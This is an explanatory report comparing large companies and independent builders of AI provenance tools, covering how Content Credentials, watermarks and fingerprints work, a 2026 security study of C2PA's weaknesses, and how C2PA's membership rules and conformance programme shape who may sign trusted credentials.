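# Who builds AI provenance tools: large companies and independent builders compared

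## What provenance tools do and who builds them

Provenance tools record the origin and history of a picture, recording, text or dataset. This record does not show whether the content is true, since a photograph with a complete and genuine history can still mislead through its caption. Interest in the tools grew as AI systems began to produce realistic images and voices, whose origin people can no longer judge by eye or ear. The two best-known systems are Content Credentials and SynthID. Content Credentials are signed file histories that follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. SynthID is a family of invisible watermarks from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Large technology companies back both, but start-ups, broadcasters, universities and individual programmers also build provenance tools.

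### One picture, four kinds of tool

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a picture of a flooded railway station and posts it on a social network. A second person screenshots the picture, crops it and reposts it with a caption naming a real city. A third person sees that copy and wants to know where it came from.

When ChatGPT made the picture, OpenAI's software attached a Content Credential, which is signed metadata. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the pixels, such as the time or lens recorded by a digital camera. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata, but a Content Credential adds a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if somebody later alters the record or the picture. The block of signed data that holds the credential is called the manifest. With the original file, the third person could learn which organisation signed it, what that organisation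 declared about how it was made, and whether the file had changed since.

The screenshot loses the manifest because the phone copies only the visible pixels into a new file. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI lists screenshots, resizing, format changes and ordinary uploads among the things that can strip or break the metadata. If the second person then opens the screenshot in an editor that signs its output, the new file has a valid credential whose history may begin at the screenshot. C2PA (2025) explains that provenance is sometimes incomplete and that a viewer can still trust the file if they trust whoever signed it last. This is sensible when a newspaper signs a picture it has checked, but the picture of the flooded station would have a genuine signature on a history that leaves out the AI step.

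A watermark is a signal placed in the content itself, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. OpenAI also puts the SynthID watermark in its images, because a screenshot copies the pixels and so may copy the signal with them. A detector is software that looks for one particular watermark, usually with a secret key, so it can show only whether a file carries that maker's mark. A watermark may hold no more than an identification number, far less than a manifest can. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) therefore recommend combining the two. The number in the watermark leads to a stored copy of the manifest, so a checker can recover the file's full history even after someone has stripped the manifest from it.

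Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged; software computes a short identifier, called a hash, from the content and looks for it in a database. A hard hash finds only exact copies. A soft hash, computed from a reduced version of the picture, can still match after small edits. A search for the flooded station succeeds only if OpenAI, a platform or a picture desk saved the original's hash. Online-safety teams use the method to catch known illegal images, which works because they already have a database to search. Different pictures can share a soft hash, so Young and colleagues want a person to review the matches, and that reviewer needs stored images as well as hashes. They reject fingerprinting as a way to get near-certain results and would use it only for manual investigations.

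Training data records list the datasets a developer used to build the model that made the picture, with their sources and sometimes their licences. A photographer who suspects that the model learned from her flood pictures would need such a record, and inspecting the railway image would not replace it. European rules also separate the two matters. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes one code of practice for marking AI output and another for documenting models, including their training data.

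Young and colleagues compare three tools that work on the picture and find weaknesses in each. Signed metadata resists forgery but is lost when a platform removes it. Watermarks survive on such platforms but lack that resistance to forgery. Fingerprints leave nothing in the file to remove. They do not credit any of the three tools, alone or combined, with withstanding a deliberate removal attack, and they expect attackers with a state's resources to defeat all of them. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and the report recommends that platforms show C2PA manifests by default. The report's findings about the limits of signed metadata run against Microsoft's interest in C2PA, so they deserve more weight.

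### What no tool can settle

Suppose the watermark survives the crop and OpenAI's public checker finds it. The third person now knows that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, but the match doesn't show that the caption is false. OpenAI warns in its help pages that a match does not confirm that an image is accurate, unedited, legally owned or shown in its proper context. Content Credentials have the same limit. A checker can establish that a record is intact and that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list, which names the issuers whose signatures a checker accepts. It cannot establish whether the signer told the truth. A camera owner can photograph a staged scene, or a picture on a screen, and sign the result.

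A negative result is harder to interpret. When the checker finds nothing, the picture may still come from OpenAI if somebody stripped the metadata, the watermark degraded, or the image predates the marking. It may also come from another company's model, whose images the checker cannot detect, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*. Or it may be a real photograph. How much a missing mark reveals depends on what share of AI systems mark their output and how often the marks last. If nearly all did and the marks nearly always lasted, an unmarked file would be good evidence of a human maker. As long as some generators don't mark their output and a determined person can remove a mark, it is weak evidence.

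That weakness can hurt honest people. Young and colleagues worry that viewers will come to distrust genuine pictures that have no record, such as those from an older camera. They also describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes real footage look synthetic or synthetic footage look real. A forged watermark would make a real photograph look synthetic, and so would a detector's mistake. This is why a detector's false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports as marked, matters. OpenAI says in its help pages that errors are rare but gives no figure.

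### Incumbents and independent builders

An incumbent is a company that already sells or runs the AI models, devices, editing software or platforms that make or show provenance marks. Examples are Google, Adobe, Microsoft, OpenAI and the video platform TikTok. An independent builder is a start-up, non-profit, university group, public body or individual that makes provenance tools without owning such a product. An incumbent can turn on a mark for its existing customers in one software update, and it earns its money from other products, so the mark can serve its larger business. An independent builder has to persuade others to install its tool, and often depends on it for income.

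Truepic is a borderline case of an independent builder. It helped found C2PA, and C2PA (2024) listed it beside Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony on the steering committee, which governs the coalition. It also has a sizeable commercial business. Biometric Update's *Truepic raises 26m to fight deepfakes and image fraud* reported about 100 customers in 2021, including insurers checking photographs of accidents. Truepic's *Newsroom* for 2026 reports authenticated images for more than 100,000 warranty claims in four months through the phone-case maker OtterBox. Truepic still belongs with the independent builders because it sells verification itself and has no AI model, social network or photo editor for the mark to protect. Its committee seat gives it influence over the rules, which is separate from ownership.

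The BBC is easier to classify if "platform" means a service that carries other people's uploads. It runs a large website and a video player, but chiefly to show its own programmes and journalism, and it sells no AI model. It is a public body that wants audiences to recognise its news as its own, and it is an independent builder even though it founded C2PA alongside Adobe and Microsoft. It also works on provenance outside the coalition. The news industry's standards body, IPTC, set up a committee to continue an earlier BBC and Microsoft project, and IPTC's *Media Provenance Committee update* names Charlie Halford of the BBC as leader of the working group on governance. In July 2026 the BBC's research department and its international charity helped the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne launch its own Content Credentials (CEETV, 2026).

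Adobe, through its Content Authenticity Initiative, publishes open-source code that any developer can use to write and read Content Credentials. Adobe is still an incumbent, since it sells Photoshop and directs the code's development. A student who builds a signing app on that code is an independent builder who depends on an incumbent's software. The app can produce signatures, but C2PA's trust list determines whether checkers treat them as trusted.

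Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also an incumbent, but it gives away AudioSeal, a watermark for AI-generated speech, together with its detector. This reduces Meta's control, because anyone can run the detector without asking the company. It also makes the watermark less secure. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle" attacks on public detectors, in which an attacker alters a file little by little and checks each version until the detector no longer finds the mark. Google controls SynthID more tightly, and OpenAI's use of it shows that an incumbent can still depend on a rival's tool.

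### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- November 2019: Adobe starts the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times Company and Twitter, and sets out the plan in *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019).
- 2020: The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times and Microsoft set up Project Origin, a provenance scheme for news. In October Adobe previews an attribution tool inside Photoshop, which it describes in *The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance* (2020).
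- February 2021: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic found C2PA to write one specification for both efforts, as C2PA (2021) announced.
- August 2023: Google DeepMind releases SynthID to a limited number of cloud customers who use its image generator Imagen, according to Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*.
- May 2026: OpenAI adopts SynthID for its images alongside Content Credentials, and extends it to audio in July.
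- August 2026: The EU's AI Act begins to require providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December.

In 2021, C2PA unified the technical standards of the Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which continued separately to build prototypes, educate people and promote adoption. Adobe's initiative was meant to let creators claim their work and viewers see how it had been edited, while Project Origin was meant to protect news on its way to the audience. In the method Microsoft (2021) describes, a publisher signs a hash of a video on release, and the signature goes into a shared ledger. The viewer's browser or video player checks the ledger before showing that the video is certified. Both efforts aimed to vouch for authentic material. Labelling AI output came later as another use of the C2PA specification,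 whereas SynthID began with it. Labelling is harder because, unlike a news publisher, someone passing off a fake wants the label removed.

Every launch on the list had a large technology company behind it. Independent builders were there from the start, but as partners.

### Uptake, robustness and capture

Three measures make it possible to compare the two groups of builders.

Uptake means how many files carry a tool's mark, how many products create, preserve or show it, and how many people can check it. Published figures often don't separate these measures. In July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok, a new member of its steering committee, had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, creator education and TikTok's own labelling tools, with no separate count for any of them. In February, C2PA (2026) counted thousands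 of organisations that implement the standard or contribute to it, but that figure doesn't show how many files reach a viewer with a credential intact.

Robustness is how well a mark withstands ordinary handling, deliberate removal and forgery. These need separate tests because a tool can pass one and fail another. The flooded station lost its manifest through ordinary handling, while a watermark that survives a screenshot may still be removed by software written to erase it. Forgery matters most when a mark is meant to show that something is authentic, because a fake mark then does more harm than a missing one.

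Capture happens when those who write a standard bend its rules in their own favour, at the expense of others who depend on it. It is the hardest of the three to measure. A list of committee members cannot prove it, because incumbents may fill a committee and still write fair rules. C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products and admits them to a public list, requires applicants to sign a legal agreement and submit evidence of security. These requirements burden small builders proportionally more than large ones, but a trust list that admitted everyone would be useless against forgers. Evidence of capture would be a rule that burdens outsiders more than security requires and benefits the companies that voted for it.

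## How a Content Credential is made and checked

Suppose a press photographer uses a camera that supports C2PA to photograph a real flood at a railway station. Her newspaper wants readers to be able to trace the picture back to her camera. For this to work, the camera must create a record that nobody can change without detection, and every program that later handles the picture must either extend that record or leave the file unchanged.

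### From the shutter to a signed file

When a photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a set of assertions, each a statement about the picture, such as the camera model, the time, the location or the action that produced it. C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and lets developers add their own. Every manifest must contain two assertions, one that lists actions such as "created" or "edited" and one, called the hard binding, that ties the manifest to that particular file.

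The hard binding contains a hash, a short identifier that software computes from the file. This kind of hash changes if even one bit of the file does. The common SHA-256 method always produces a 256-bit hash, whatever the file's size, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

The camera then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a claim, and signs the claim. A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from the data with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate is a document, signed by the organisation that issues it, that confirms who holds a public key and until what date. Secure websites and signed PDFs rely on the same type of certificate. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) defines the manifest as the package that holds the assertions, the claim and the signature.

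Each layer reveals changes to the one beneath it. If someone repaints the water level, the picture no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If they replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If they then update the claim to match, the signature fails, and they cannot make a new one in the camera's name without its private key.

A camera's clock is easy to set wrong, so the specification lets the camera get a time stamp from a time-stamping authority, a server that receives a hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. The stamp proves that the signed record existed by that time. If the camera has no connection, software can add the stamp later, as long as the certificate has not yet expired. Without a stamp, C2PA treats the manifest as invalid once the certificate expires, because a checker can no longer tell whether the signing happened before then.

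An issuer can also revoke a certificate before it expires, for example after a thief obtains the private key. C2PA recommends, but does not require, that the manifest include the issuer's confirmation that the certificate was still valid when the camera signed. Getting this confirmation also requires an internet connection, but software can add it later.

Finally, the camera writes the manifest into the JPEG file. Some formats, such as plain text and certain raw camera files, can't hold a manifest, so it goes into a separate file.

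### An edit adds a second manifest

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture in a program that supports C2PA. These edits change the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. The program therefore checks the camera's manifest, records the result and writes a second manifest for the new version. This manifest has its own assertions, a new hash and a signature made with a different certificate.

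The second manifest refers to the first as an ingredient, C2PA's word for earlier material that went into a file. The camera's picture is a "parent", meaning the edited version was made directly from it. A logo pasted in by the editor would be a "component", and a prompt typed into an AI image generator would be an "input". The file contains both manifests, and checkers start from the newest, which C2PA calls the active manifest.

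Once only the cropped version is circulating, nobody can test the camera's hash against the original pixels. A reader can still confirm that the camera's signature is genuine, but has to rely on the editing program to link that signature to the picture on the screen. Every signature in the file will still be valid even if the program's list of edits leaves something out.

### What a checker tests

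Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, can now check Content Credentials. A user presses and holds a picture, taps "Info" and finds a panel called "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Websites and desktop programs offer more detailed checks.

Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), sets out the steps in order. The checker first finds the active manifest and its claim. It then examines the signature, the timestamp and any revocation information, followed by the assertions and the ingredients. Finally, it recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

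C2PA grades a checked manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest has the right structure. A valid one is also well-formed, and its signature and hashes match. A trusted one is also valid, and its signer's certificate leads back to an issuer on a trust list controlled by C2PA. Anyone can issue themselves a certificate and sign with it, so only the trusted grade gives the reader useful information about the signer.

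If the newspaper's picture reaches that grade, the reader can conclude that the protected parts of the file have not changed since the last signing and that the signer held a recognised certificate. The assertions may still be false, and the panel in Google Messages does not label pictures as real or fake.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced files whose valid manifest declares a human author while an invisible watermark in the pixels marks the same picture as AI-generated. Both checks succeed because they run independently. A checker that ran both could at least warn of the conflict.

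The reliability of a trusted result also depends on how well the signing device resists tampering by its owner. C2PA's certificates record a security level, and Young and colleagues want checkers to show users when that level is low. They think conventional offline cameras cannot give near-certain results, and they call for secure hardware inside the device. But in August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated image in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that a public checker accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security level.

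### How the record gets lost

These checks work only if the manifest reaches the reader. A screenshot does not include the manifest, and conversion to another format often removes it, because the converter decodes the picture and writes a new file without the data it does not support. If the converter copied the old manifest across, the checker would report a fault, because the new file has different bytes and its hash would not match. The converter has to sign a new manifest, as the newspaper's editing program did. Many social networks resize uploads without doing this.

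C2PA states in its security guidance that the design does not protect against complete removal of a manifest. Someone who wants to hide where a picture came from can therefore remove the manifest instead of forging one.

C2PA's partial remedy is the "durable" Content Credential, a copy of the manifest kept in an online repository. A checker finds the copy through a watermark or fingerprint. The copy describes the original file, so its hash will not match a screenshot, and the link between the two is only as reliable as the watermark or fingerprint. C2PA does not prescribe a central repository, so the checker also has to find the right one. In September 2025 C2PA's members were still discussing how checkers should do this, and had built only trial versions of a look-up service.

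### The 2026 security study

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the system does what it was designed to do. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Neal Krawetz runs Hacker Factor, a computer forensics firm, and Edward Zieglar works at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Krawetz has criticised C2PA since 2021 and develops a competing format called SEAL, so he has an interest in the outcome. The NSA, however, had presented the technology favourably in *CSI Content Credentials*, an information sheet written with partner agencies in January 2025. The study's main examples are files that anyone can put through a public checker, so the team's loyalties matter less.

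According to the announcement of a talk, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the team reviewed the specification, ran sample files through several public checkers, examined how Google's Pixel 10 phone implements C2PA, and carried out the first formal-methods analysis of the protocol. In such an analysis, researchers model the exchange of messages mathematically, with an attacker who can intercept and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. Software then searches for every essentially different way the exchange can unfold, including ones the designers did not foresee.

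Rosenthol (2025), an Adobe employee, announced version 2.2 of the specification in May 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues analysed that version and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They write in their summary that the vulnerabilities persist through versions 2.3 and 2.4, though the summary does not describe a separate formal analysis of either.

They measured C2PA against five goals, two of which C2PA claims for itself. A checker should detect tampering with the claim, and it should detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team added three that it considers essential for any such system:

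- The device that signs and the checker should agree on the timestamp.
- Checkers that use the same version and trust lists should reach the same result.
- A checker should notice a change to any part of the file.

The study concludes that C2PA meets none of the five goals. Its failure on the last three is as much a criticism of what C2PA set out to do as of what it delivered. The first two failures are more serious, but they don't mean that anyone has broken the signatures. In its February announcement, UMBC still credited C2PA with making its assertions tamper-evident. The April summary counts that goal as failed because checkers may accept a certificate after its issuer has revoked it. Someone who controls a compromised key can sign any claim, which defeats the protections built on the signature. The chain from signature to picture still works when the key is safe.

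### Revoked certificates and the Nikon Z6 III

Nikon's Z6 III shows what happens when revocation fails. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing to the camera. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found a fault in its multiple-exposure mode that let it sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack then used the fault to obtain a valid Nikon signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, as PetaPixel reported in *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

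Nikon told its users that it would invalidate the certificates already on their cameras, and that credentials on pictures they had signed "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The suspension alone could not do this. Cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Old signatures would fail only if checking programs looked up whether Nikon had revoked the certificate, and Horshack found that the available programs did not do so by default. When he turned the look-up on, his forged pictures failed. He thought Nikon had done all it could, and he asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make the look-up the default.

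Golaszewski and colleagues date Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. More than six months later, they found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on a forged picture as valid, while Verifieddit, another checker certified by C2PA, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so a user who saw both results could not have known which to believe.

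The study attributes C2PA's decision to leave the revocation check optional to privacy concerns. The specification allows only one method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the checker queries the issuer's server about a particular certificate. The issuer may then learn who is looking at which picture. The specification forbids the older method, in which the checker downloads a complete list of revoked certificates and searches it locally. The researchers think C2PA chose the wrong method, because downloading a list reveals far less about the user.

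Optional checks also protect privacy less than they seem to. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) draws on the full study to describe what checking services can learn about their users. Websites that ask for an upload receive the whole file, the user's network address and the time of the check. Even a checker that ran on the user's own device contacted a server once a minute while it was open. If a journalist is examining footage from a war zone, that traffic could reveal what she is working on and when.

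C2PA is also lenient because signatures are meant to last. An early version of its specification let a manifest pass validation indefinitely, even if the certificate behind it later expired or the issuer revoked it. That works for a company that retires an old key in good order, since its archive should remain valid, but not for the Z6 III, whose signatures were unreliable from the day the firmware came out. A workable rule has to treat the two cases differently, which requires the checker to look up revocation.

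### Timestamps and unprotected parts of a file

The camera signs before it gets a timestamp, so the signature does not cover the timestamp. The formal analysis showed that someone can therefore replace the original timestamp without leaving any sign of the change in the signed data. The researchers changed the date on a sample picture this way, and the Verify website run by Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original. Some certified checkers also accepted conflicting timestamps as valid.

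As long as the authorities that issue timestamps are honest, a replacement timestamp can only show the time when someone requested it. Replacing the timestamp can therefore make the photographer's picture look newer than it is, which might help someone dispute that she was first at the station, but it can't by itself make a recent picture look old. The study proposes placing a timestamp inside a signed assertion, so that replacing it later would break the signature.

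The other gap is that the hash cannot cover the whole file, because the manifest sits in the file and cannot contain a hash of itself. C2PA also lets developers leave out other parts of the file, known as exclusion ranges, so that a photographer can delete her location later without invalidating the credential. But anyone else can also change the data in an exclusion range, and the checker will not report an error.

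Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts its GPS data there. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture from the phone, and ProofMode Verify, a certified checker, displayed the false location without a warning. A genuine photograph of the flooded station could therefore appear to come from a different city. A caption can also give a false location, but readers have more reason to believe one that appears beside a valid signature. The Pixel followed the specification. The researchers propose extra signatures that would protect the location from alteration while still letting photographers remove it.

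Exclusion ranges can undermine dates as well. In October 2026, Buchanan published a signed picture showing a lottery's winning numbers, with a timestamp from hours before the draw (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026). The time-stamping authority had worked correctly, and the forgery left the stamp untouched. It relied only on exclusion ranges. The signature calculations skip those ranges, so newer content can carry a genuine older date.

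### Credentials that expire and checkers that disagree

Arizona's Secretary of State piloted C2PA. A picture from the pilot passed verification in January 2025, but a year later it failed in both the Verify website and Adobe's Inspect, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They compare the short life of some credentials with the retention periods required by US law: 22 months for election records, 25 months for certain financial records and two years for political advertisements.

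C2PA handles certificate expiry with a timestamp, which lets a checker confirm that content was signed while the certificate was current. C2PA also planned to freeze its interim trust list in January 2026. In a presentation for IPTC, the news industry's standards body, Quinn (2025) said that content signed with a certificate from that list would always count as valid under the older rules, provided it was signed within the certificate's lifetime. This works only if the checker has reliable evidence of when the content was signed and its developers continue to support the older rules. A newspaper that wants its flood pictures to pass the check in ten years therefore depends on other companies' decisions about their software.

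The Nikon picture was one of several cases in which checkers contradicted each other. Users could also get conflicting answers about whether AI had generated the same image. The study attributes these conflicts to several causes. Claims do not state which version of the specification they follow, so a checker may apply the wrong rules. The specification also lets checkers ignore malformed fields and makes important features optional. Certification does not catch the differences because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine the source code or how the products behave. C2PA has described the conformance programme as a guarantee that certified products work together, but the Nikon results seem inconsistent with that description.

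The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The weaknesses matter more for some of these uses than for others. A reader looking at a new picture that a newspaper has signed with its own certificate and posted on its own website depends little on revocation, old timestamps or GPS data, but a court deciding two years later where and when someone took the picture depends on all three.

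### C2PA's position and what has changed

C2PA does not appear to have replied to the study publicly. The closest it has come is a September 2025 paper responding to earlier critics, which presents flexibility as a design goal. The paper explains that a device with few resources may implement only part of the specification, and that a camera without a connection cannot fetch a timestamp or a revocation record when it signs. These are good reasons for leniency towards cameras. They are much weaker for checkers, which were what failed in the Nikon case and usually run on phones and computers that are already online.

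The same paper acknowledges that C2PA had not requested an independent review of its specifications. It pointed to two public reviews by others, one of them the NSA's information sheet. In January 2026 Young and colleagues, who work for a founding member, asked C2PA to promote continuous, intensive attack testing of its specifications and products. They also wanted the lists of trusted signers updated promptly after security incidents. Their report came out before the study, and the two agree on these points.

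Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, both of which predate the study's publication in April, incorporated some of their suggestions, but they do not list which ones. One change may concern ordinary camera metadata, since the first Pixel 10 software left important items of this metadata out of the signed claim, according to the UMBC announcement. C2PA described the security changes in version 2.3 only in general terms, as improvements to data validation and tamper detection.

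Outsiders found the faults, but only established companies and the coalition they lead could fix them. Horshack exposed the Z6 III's fault from home, but fixing it required new firmware from Nikon and different default settings in other people's checkers. C2PA published version 2.4 in April 2026, the month the study appeared, and according to the researchers it addresses none of their concerns. They still want mandatory revocation checks, timestamps that cannot be swapped, protection for the whole file and independent security audits of certified products.

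## Who writes the C2PA rules and who may sign

C2PA's steering committee must approve every new version of the specification, including any that would make revocation checks mandatory. It also governs the conformance programme, which a product must pass before checkers will grade its signatures as trusted. Eight of the committee's eleven member organisations are incumbents, so the companies that stand to gain most from the rules have the most influence over how they are written.

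### Members, fees and votes

C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that supplies ready-made legal agreements to companies that want to write a standard together. The foundation checks that C2PA keeps to its non-profit rules and otherwise leaves decisions to the members. The current terms, dated 29 October 2025, appear in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025). They set out three levels of membership:

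- Steering members pay $35,000 a year, sit on the steering committee and can join every working group.
- General members pay $5,000 a year and can join every working group and vote there.
- Contributors pay nothing. They can propose text in the working groups that the committee opens to them, but they have no vote when a group fails to agree.

C2PA tells prospective members in an introductory presentation that steering seats are by invitation, general membership is by application and the contributor level is open to all. It also offers a tier for non-profits. Steering and general members must also join the Linux Foundation, which manages C2PA's money. An earlier agreement from the Joint Development Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, has the same three levels and sets the steering fee at $27,000.

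At full price, the 11 steering and 37 general members would pay a total of $570,000 a year, about two thirds of it from the steering committee. The fee would be negligible for Google or Amazon but not for a start-up, which also cannot get a seat on the committee without an invitation.

A working group must approve the draft of a new specification, and at least 30 days later the chairperson puts it to the steering committee for approval. Each body first seeks consensus, which the agreement defines as general agreement without sustained opposition. Its chairperson judges whether it has reached consensus. If it hasn't, the draft needs votes from at least 75% of all active voting members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Members count as active if they have taken part in at least one meeting or decision, or proposed text, in the previous three months.

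The committee had six founding members. By May 2024 it had eight, according to *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024). C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven. The newest is TikTok, which was a general member until July 2026.

| Date | Steering committee | Votes needed if all are active | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Adobe, Arm, BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic | 5 | 2 |
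| May 2024 | Adobe, BBC, Google, Intel, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, Truepic | 6 | 3 |
| Since July 2026 | Adobe, Amazon, BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok, Truepic | 9 | 3 |

Passing a rule takes nine votes, so the eight incumbents need the support of Publicis, the BBC or Truepic. In 2021 the BBC and Truepic, the two independent builders, could have blocked a proposal together, but they now need a third vote. Publicis, an advertising group, might supply it, since it fits neither category of builder neatly. The BBC and Truepic could block proposals by themselves again if only seven members were active, but this is unlikely because the test for staying active is so easy.

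The eight would, however, have enough votes to demote an opponent. A steering member's vote doesn't count on its own demotion to general membership, which leaves ten voters, and eight of them are enough. The same rule applies to expelling a member from C2PA. The incumbents compete with one another, so it's hard to imagine all eight combining against the BBC, but a small member knows the rule exists when it considers holding out.

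General members have more influence at the drafting stage. If all 48 paying members joined the technical working group, a draft would need 36 votes, and the eleven steering members could neither pass nor block it on their own. General members include Canon, Nikon, Samsung, the Associated Press and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. The steering committee can still reject a draft that the group has approved.

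A member that loses a vote has little recourse. Under the 2025 terms, steering members and working group participants can appeal only against errors of procedure. The steering committee's chairperson decides appeals from steering members, while working group participants appeal to the committee. The earlier agreement did not limit appeals to procedure, but it promised only that the chairperson and committee would consider an appeal in good faith and answer it in writing.

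Outsiders cannot follow C2PA's unpublished discussions either, because members need approval to disclose them. A non-member can take part in a working group only if its participants agree and the non-member signs a contract. That contract gives C2PA a permanent licence to use the person's suggestions, with no duty to adopt them, and forbids the person to circulate unpublished drafts. The duty of confidentiality normally ended after five years under the earlier agreement, but it has no time limit under the new one.

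### The route to a trusted signature

These rules govern who writes the specification. Anyone may build on it without joining C2PA or paying a licence fee, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. But a trusted signature requires a certificate from an issuer on C2PA's trust list, and those issuers may issue certificates only to products that have passed the conformance programme.

Until the end of 2025, developers had a much easier route. They could buy a certificate from any issuer and ask C2PA to add it to the interim trust list, which C2PA (2025) described as unofficial and internally maintained. An email-signing certificate was usually the simplest and cheapest kind, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*.

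A developer now has to satisfy C2PA first and then an issuer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the first step. The developer submits an expression of interest, signs a legal agreement with C2PA and completes a template describing the product's security, including how it generates and stores signing keys and prevents their misuse. The developer also supplies diagrams and other documents, and resolves any questions with the programme's staff.

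Each certificate includes a security level, which C2PA calls an assurance level and which is currently 1 or 2. Level 2 requires stricter controls, such as keeping keys in secure hardware, while Level 1 is open to products that cannot meet those requirements.

SSL, a company that issues certificates, explains the second part in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. SSL asks for C2PA's letter of conformance and a file containing the product's public key. It then confirms the applicant's business registration, checks that the organisation is operating and has authorised contacts, and validates the product. A volunteer who writes a sound signing app but has no registered business would struggle to pass these checks.

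Price has become less of a barrier. Issuers set their own fees and now compete with one another. DigiCert (2025) announced that it was among the first on the trust list, and Irdeto (2026), a video security company, joined in April. SSL gives each conforming product one Level 1 certificate free for a year, with up to 10,000 timestamps. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove, SSL's chief executive, argues that small teams are doing the most innovative work on content authenticity and that enterprise prices would shut them out. SSL presumably hopes that some of these teams will later pay for its premium tier, which includes templates that help applicants prepare their security documents. Developers who can't afford that tier have to prepare the documents without this help.

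A small builder can't avoid this by becoming an issuer. Truepic, which has sold C2PA certificates, estimated that setting up a private certificate authority costs five to six figures.

Products have to keep up with changes to the specification and the programme, so passing once is not enough. In *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, Shanley (2026) of DigiCert says conformance is like product certification, not like taking part in an open-source project. DigiCert sells a signing service that lets developers avoid this work. An app sends the service a file and gets back a signed copy. The certificate then identifies the service that signed, and the file has to leave the user's device. That may suit an advertising agency, but it's a poor fit for an app meant to protect someone filming police violence.

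Open-source projects have a further difficulty because a certificate belongs to one product, whose private key must stay secret. A project therefore cannot publish the key with its code, and people who build their own copy of the program have to sign without it.

C2PA publishes a searchable list of conforming products on its Conformance Explorer website, but its description of the programme gives no totals by type of company. Independent builders do have products accepted, as ProofMode did with its checker, but a checker only reads credentials and needs no signing certificate. SSL's customers include the French watermarking company Imatag, the start-up Numbers and the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne, according to its page *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. SSL also sells identity certificates on that page, so the names don't show how many of them have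 a conforming product.

Applicants must complete a lot of paperwork, but the inspection is fairly light. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), when Scott Perry presented the programme in May 2025, applicants had to declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues found much the same a year later, and add that the programme set no security requirements for checkers.

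### Has anyone captured C2PA?

The rules make capture possible, but they are not evidence that it has happened. The clearest opportunity is in the committee's votes, where eight incumbents together need one ally to pass a rule. The incumbents also help decide whom to invite, and the confidentiality terms hide how anyone voted, so outsiders have to judge the committee by the rules it produces.

The fees are weak evidence, because they pay for a place in the discussion, and a developer who pays nothing can still use the specification and apply to the conformance programme. Contributors can also propose text without charge, though they have no vote. They now include The New York Times and CBC/Radio-Canada, which helped start the projects that C2PA brought together, and Intel, one of C2PA's founders.

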